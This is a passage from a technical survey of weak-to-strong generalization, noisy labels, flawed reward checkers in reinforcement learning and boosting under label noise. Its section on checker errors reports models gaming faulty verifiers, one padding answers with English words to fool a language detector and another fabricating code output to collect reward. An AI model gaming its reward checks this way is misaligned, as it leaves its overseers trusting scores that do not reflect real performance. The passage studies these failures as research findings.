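The large samples that near-chance labels require make this worse, because a sample large enough to reveal a faint signal can also reveal an equally faint bias. If label errors are independent, a student with d = 100 and a target error of 0.1 needs about 2.5 million labels at 51% accuracy. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 49% on a tenth of the inputs. That group receives 250,000 labels, and on average the wrong ones outnumber the right ones by 5,000, which is ten times the typical fluctuation. A student that can treat the group separately will therefore learn the mistake.

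Checking for such biases also takes many clean labels. Telling 51% accuracy from 49% on a single group, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,800. By the same budget formula, 1,000 would have been enough to train the student directly.

### Mistakes the student does not copy

A student can still do well if it can't represent the supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai work this out exactly for linear regression with squared error. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that its features can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two examples in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisor's error falls outside what the student can represent, and 6 when most of it falls inside.

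Weak labels alone may not reveal whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai describe two possible truths that are consistent with the same weak labels and lead to the same trained student. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. Even unlimited weak labels can't distinguish the two, but a few clean labels can. The number of clean labels needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m−1 unknown quantities, however many features the student has. The result is for numerical labels and squared error, so it doesn't specifically address labels near chance.

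Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, relate the student's improvement to its "misfit", the average discrepancy between its predictions and the supervisor's:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + a remainder.

A student that reproduces its supervisor's answers has zero misfit and gains nothing. A student with positive misfit may not improve either, because it can depart from its supervisor in the wrong direction. The remainder in the inequality accounts for this, and it is zero when the student predicts the average of the predictions of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason to train on the combined labels of several supervisors. The inequality holds for supervisors of any quality, but it doesn't give the number of examples needed when label accuracy is near chance.

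Combining supervisors removes only the mistakes they don't share. Gupta and Joshi report Kohli's finding that a panel of nine leading language model judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Lang and colleagues (2024) take the same idea further. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) summarise *From Linear to Nonlinear* as proving that a student can outperform its supervisor when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Xu and colleagues describe the condition in terms of neighbourhoods of the data, and say it lets the student correct wrong labels. Neither summary gives the label accuracy required.

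Oh and colleagues study how the outcome depends on the number of weak labels. Each input contains two signals, each easy or hard, and a patch of random noise. The supervisor is a linear model, which can't use hard signals because a hard signal and its exact negative stand for the same label. On inputs with only hard signals, it is right half the time. The student is a small neural network that can learn both kinds.

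In a simulation, 40% of the inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had one of each. The supervisor was right 85.1% of the time. The student's results depended on how many of its labels it trained on:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them but remained about as accurate as the supervisor.
- With 2,000, it overtook the supervisor.
- With 20,000, it became nearly perfect early in training. As training continued, it began to fit the wrong labels and its accuracy fell again.

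The student succeeds because of the mixed inputs, which contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor labels these inputs correctly using the easy signal. The student learns the hard signal from them and can then use it on inputs that contain only the hard signal.

Oh and colleagues prove that the number of labels this takes grows as one over the square of the share of mixed inputs, much as the number needed under coin-flip noise grows as 1/ρ². With all constants set to one, their formula gives about 150 labels for the simulation, which is between the 75 that failed and the 2,000 that succeeded. The theorem assumes that mixed inputs are considerably more common than inputs with only hard signals, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that guesses on almost every input. The labels in the simulation were 85% accurate overall and at chance only on the hard inputs.

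A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave a similar but weaker pattern. The supervisor was about 86% accurate. Its student reached 84.6% with 500 labels, 88.5% with 1,500 and 86.6% with 2,500. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of up to four points.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which no number of weak labels is enough for the usual methods. The paper assumes that a language model first selects a hidden concept, roughly a way of approaching the question, and then answers accordingly. The pretrained student can answer well under every concept but selects them in the wrong proportions. The supervisor selects concepts in the right proportions, but its answers under each one are biased.

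Training on both sources leaves an error that depends on the biases and doesn't shrink with more samples. In a second approach, the student sees some weak answers and is asked to write better ones, but this also falls short because it can infer the wrong concept from the examples. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a third, idealised method converges to the right answers, but they doubt that it is practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their model doesn't specify how accurate the weak labels are, so it can't be used to determine whether labels near chance are worse than others.

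Of these theories, only Wu and Sahai's has labels whose overall accuracy is close to chance. In their theory, the student goes from chance to nearly perfect accuracy. Oh and colleagues point out that linear analyses of this kind rely on specific assumptions about how the student's features differ from the supervisor's.

### Random and systematic errors in a checker's marks

In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers that the checker marks, so it can change how often the checker is wrong. Suppose a checker passes any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it at first. The false-positive rate is then 1% and J is 0.99. Random errors at that rate would hardly slow training. But once the model puts the word in every answer, the checker passes everything and J falls to zero.

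Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on sums of decimal numbers. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which began by solving about 20% of the sums and reached about 90% with a perfect checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. (Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers.)

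Most systematic false negatives also caused only a delay. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. One checker accepted answers that were close to the right number. Within about 50 steps it accepted nearly all wrong answers, and improvement stalled. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

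The difference comes from what else the model does when it uses the word. Answers that open with "Certainly" still contain ordinary arithmetic, but with "python" the model learned to write code and then make up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues checked, for many three-word phrases, whether answers containing the phrase were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if those answers were worse and to a plateau if they were better. Rare phrases found in worse answers mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

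Random and systematic errors are hard to compare at equal rates, because only random errors keep their rate during training. Still, one of these experiments shows that the error rate can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses and restricted it to near misses on one side of the right answer, either above or below. It then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided rewards taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

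Using a perfect checker on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but combined it with correct reasoning.

Some systematic errors are hard for a model to exploit because they are specific to particular questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on an answer key containing wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The model easily reproduced its own mistakes, earning about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong key as from the right one.

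Zhu and Kang also tried an answer key of random whole numbers, which did more harm than the model's own mistakes and left the model less accurate than before training. So systematic errors are not always worse than random ones. But a random key is very different from a coin-flipping checker, because it marks nearly every right answer wrong, while a coin-flipping checker with a noise rate below one half passes most of them.

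Methods designed for random errors didn't repair the damage. When half the answer key was wrong, all five improved training methods that Zhu and Kang tested scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data, including a correction that was given the true error rates. Human mistakes had a similar effect. In a sample of 600 questions that ask a model to write a database query, Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of the reference answers. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the original.

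These losses seem to conflict with Lv and colleagues' finding that a model lost less than four points when 40% of questions had their rewards reversed. Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference to the kind of error. Lv and colleagues chose the questions at random, while Zhu and Kang's wrong answers followed the model's tendencies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on separate experiments with different models and training methods.

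Their survey has other evidence that real errors don't behave like random ones. Yuchen Yan and colleagues found that training with judges of 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than it started, while judges of 92% or more improved it. If the errors were random, any judge with J above zero should help. The comparison is rough, because an accurate judge can have a low J if most answers are of one kind. Zhang, however, used programming tests that passed some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The model had apparently not learned to trigger the errors more often.

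### Why boosting is not a counterexample

Boosting uses clean labels to combine many rules, each barely better than chance, into a weighted vote that can be as accurate as desired. It therefore doesn't show that labels barely better than chance are enough.

A booster repeatedly calls a weak learner, a procedure that finds a slightly useful rule for any weighting of the examples. After each call, the booster gives more weight to the examples that the latest rule got wrong. If the rule was right on 55% of the weight, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by 55/45, or about 1.22, relative to the others. The rule is right on exactly half of the new weight, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

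The vote works because the rules make different mistakes. If three rules are each wrong about a different third of the travellers, each is right only 67% of the time, but their majority vote is always right. To find rules like these, the booster needs the true labels, which show where the previous rules failed. If it used the weak supervisor's labels instead, the supervisor's own rule would appear to have no errors, and the booster would learn to copy it.

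The formulas look alike, which adds to the confusion. da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, even use the term "weak-to-strong learning" for boosting. They give the general requirement as order

d/(εγ²)

examples, plus a term for the failure probability. Here d is the VC dimension of the weak rules and γ is the correlation that each rule must have with the true labels, on whichever weighting it was trained. This is the same expression as d/(ερ²), with γ in place of ρ. But γ describes the rules and ρ describes the labels. The 1/γ² arises because votes among many weak rules can produce far more labellings than a single rule can, so the booster has more to learn.

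The factor is smaller for some kinds of rule, such as those that compare one feature with a cutoff, which da Cunha and colleagues study. For these rules, with D features and D below 1/γ², the number of examples needed grows only as √D/(εγ), up to logarithmic factors. For 100 features and γ = 0.02, √D/γ is 500, whereas the general formula gives more than 10,000 for d/γ². No choice of rules similarly reduces the 1/ρ² factor due to label noise.

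Label noise limits boosting even when the flips are independent. Kalai and Servedio (2003), in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, adapt a booster so that its true error comes as close as desired to the noise rate η. They also prove that no efficient booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can guarantee a lower error. The proof, like most cryptography, assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. At a noise rate of 0.49, the guaranteed error is about 49%, so boosting adds almost nothing.

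A weak learner may give a useless answer when one label is more common. If 70% of travellers are innocent, the rule "nobody smuggles" is right 70% of the time and meets the weak learner's requirements. To get a better rule, the booster has to supply a sample with equal numbers of smugglers and innocents. With clean labels, it can do this by discarding some of the innocents. With a noise rate of 0.45, only 34% of the travellers recorded as smugglers really are, so even a sample made up entirely of recorded smugglers is mostly innocent. This happens whenever the rarer true label has a probability below the noise rate η.

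Kalai and Servedio show that a slightly stronger weak learner avoids this limit. Each of its rules must have a covariance with the true labels above some fixed positive amount, which rules out constant answers such as "nobody smuggles". Their booster can then reach any desired accuracy from noisy labels, provided the flips are independent.
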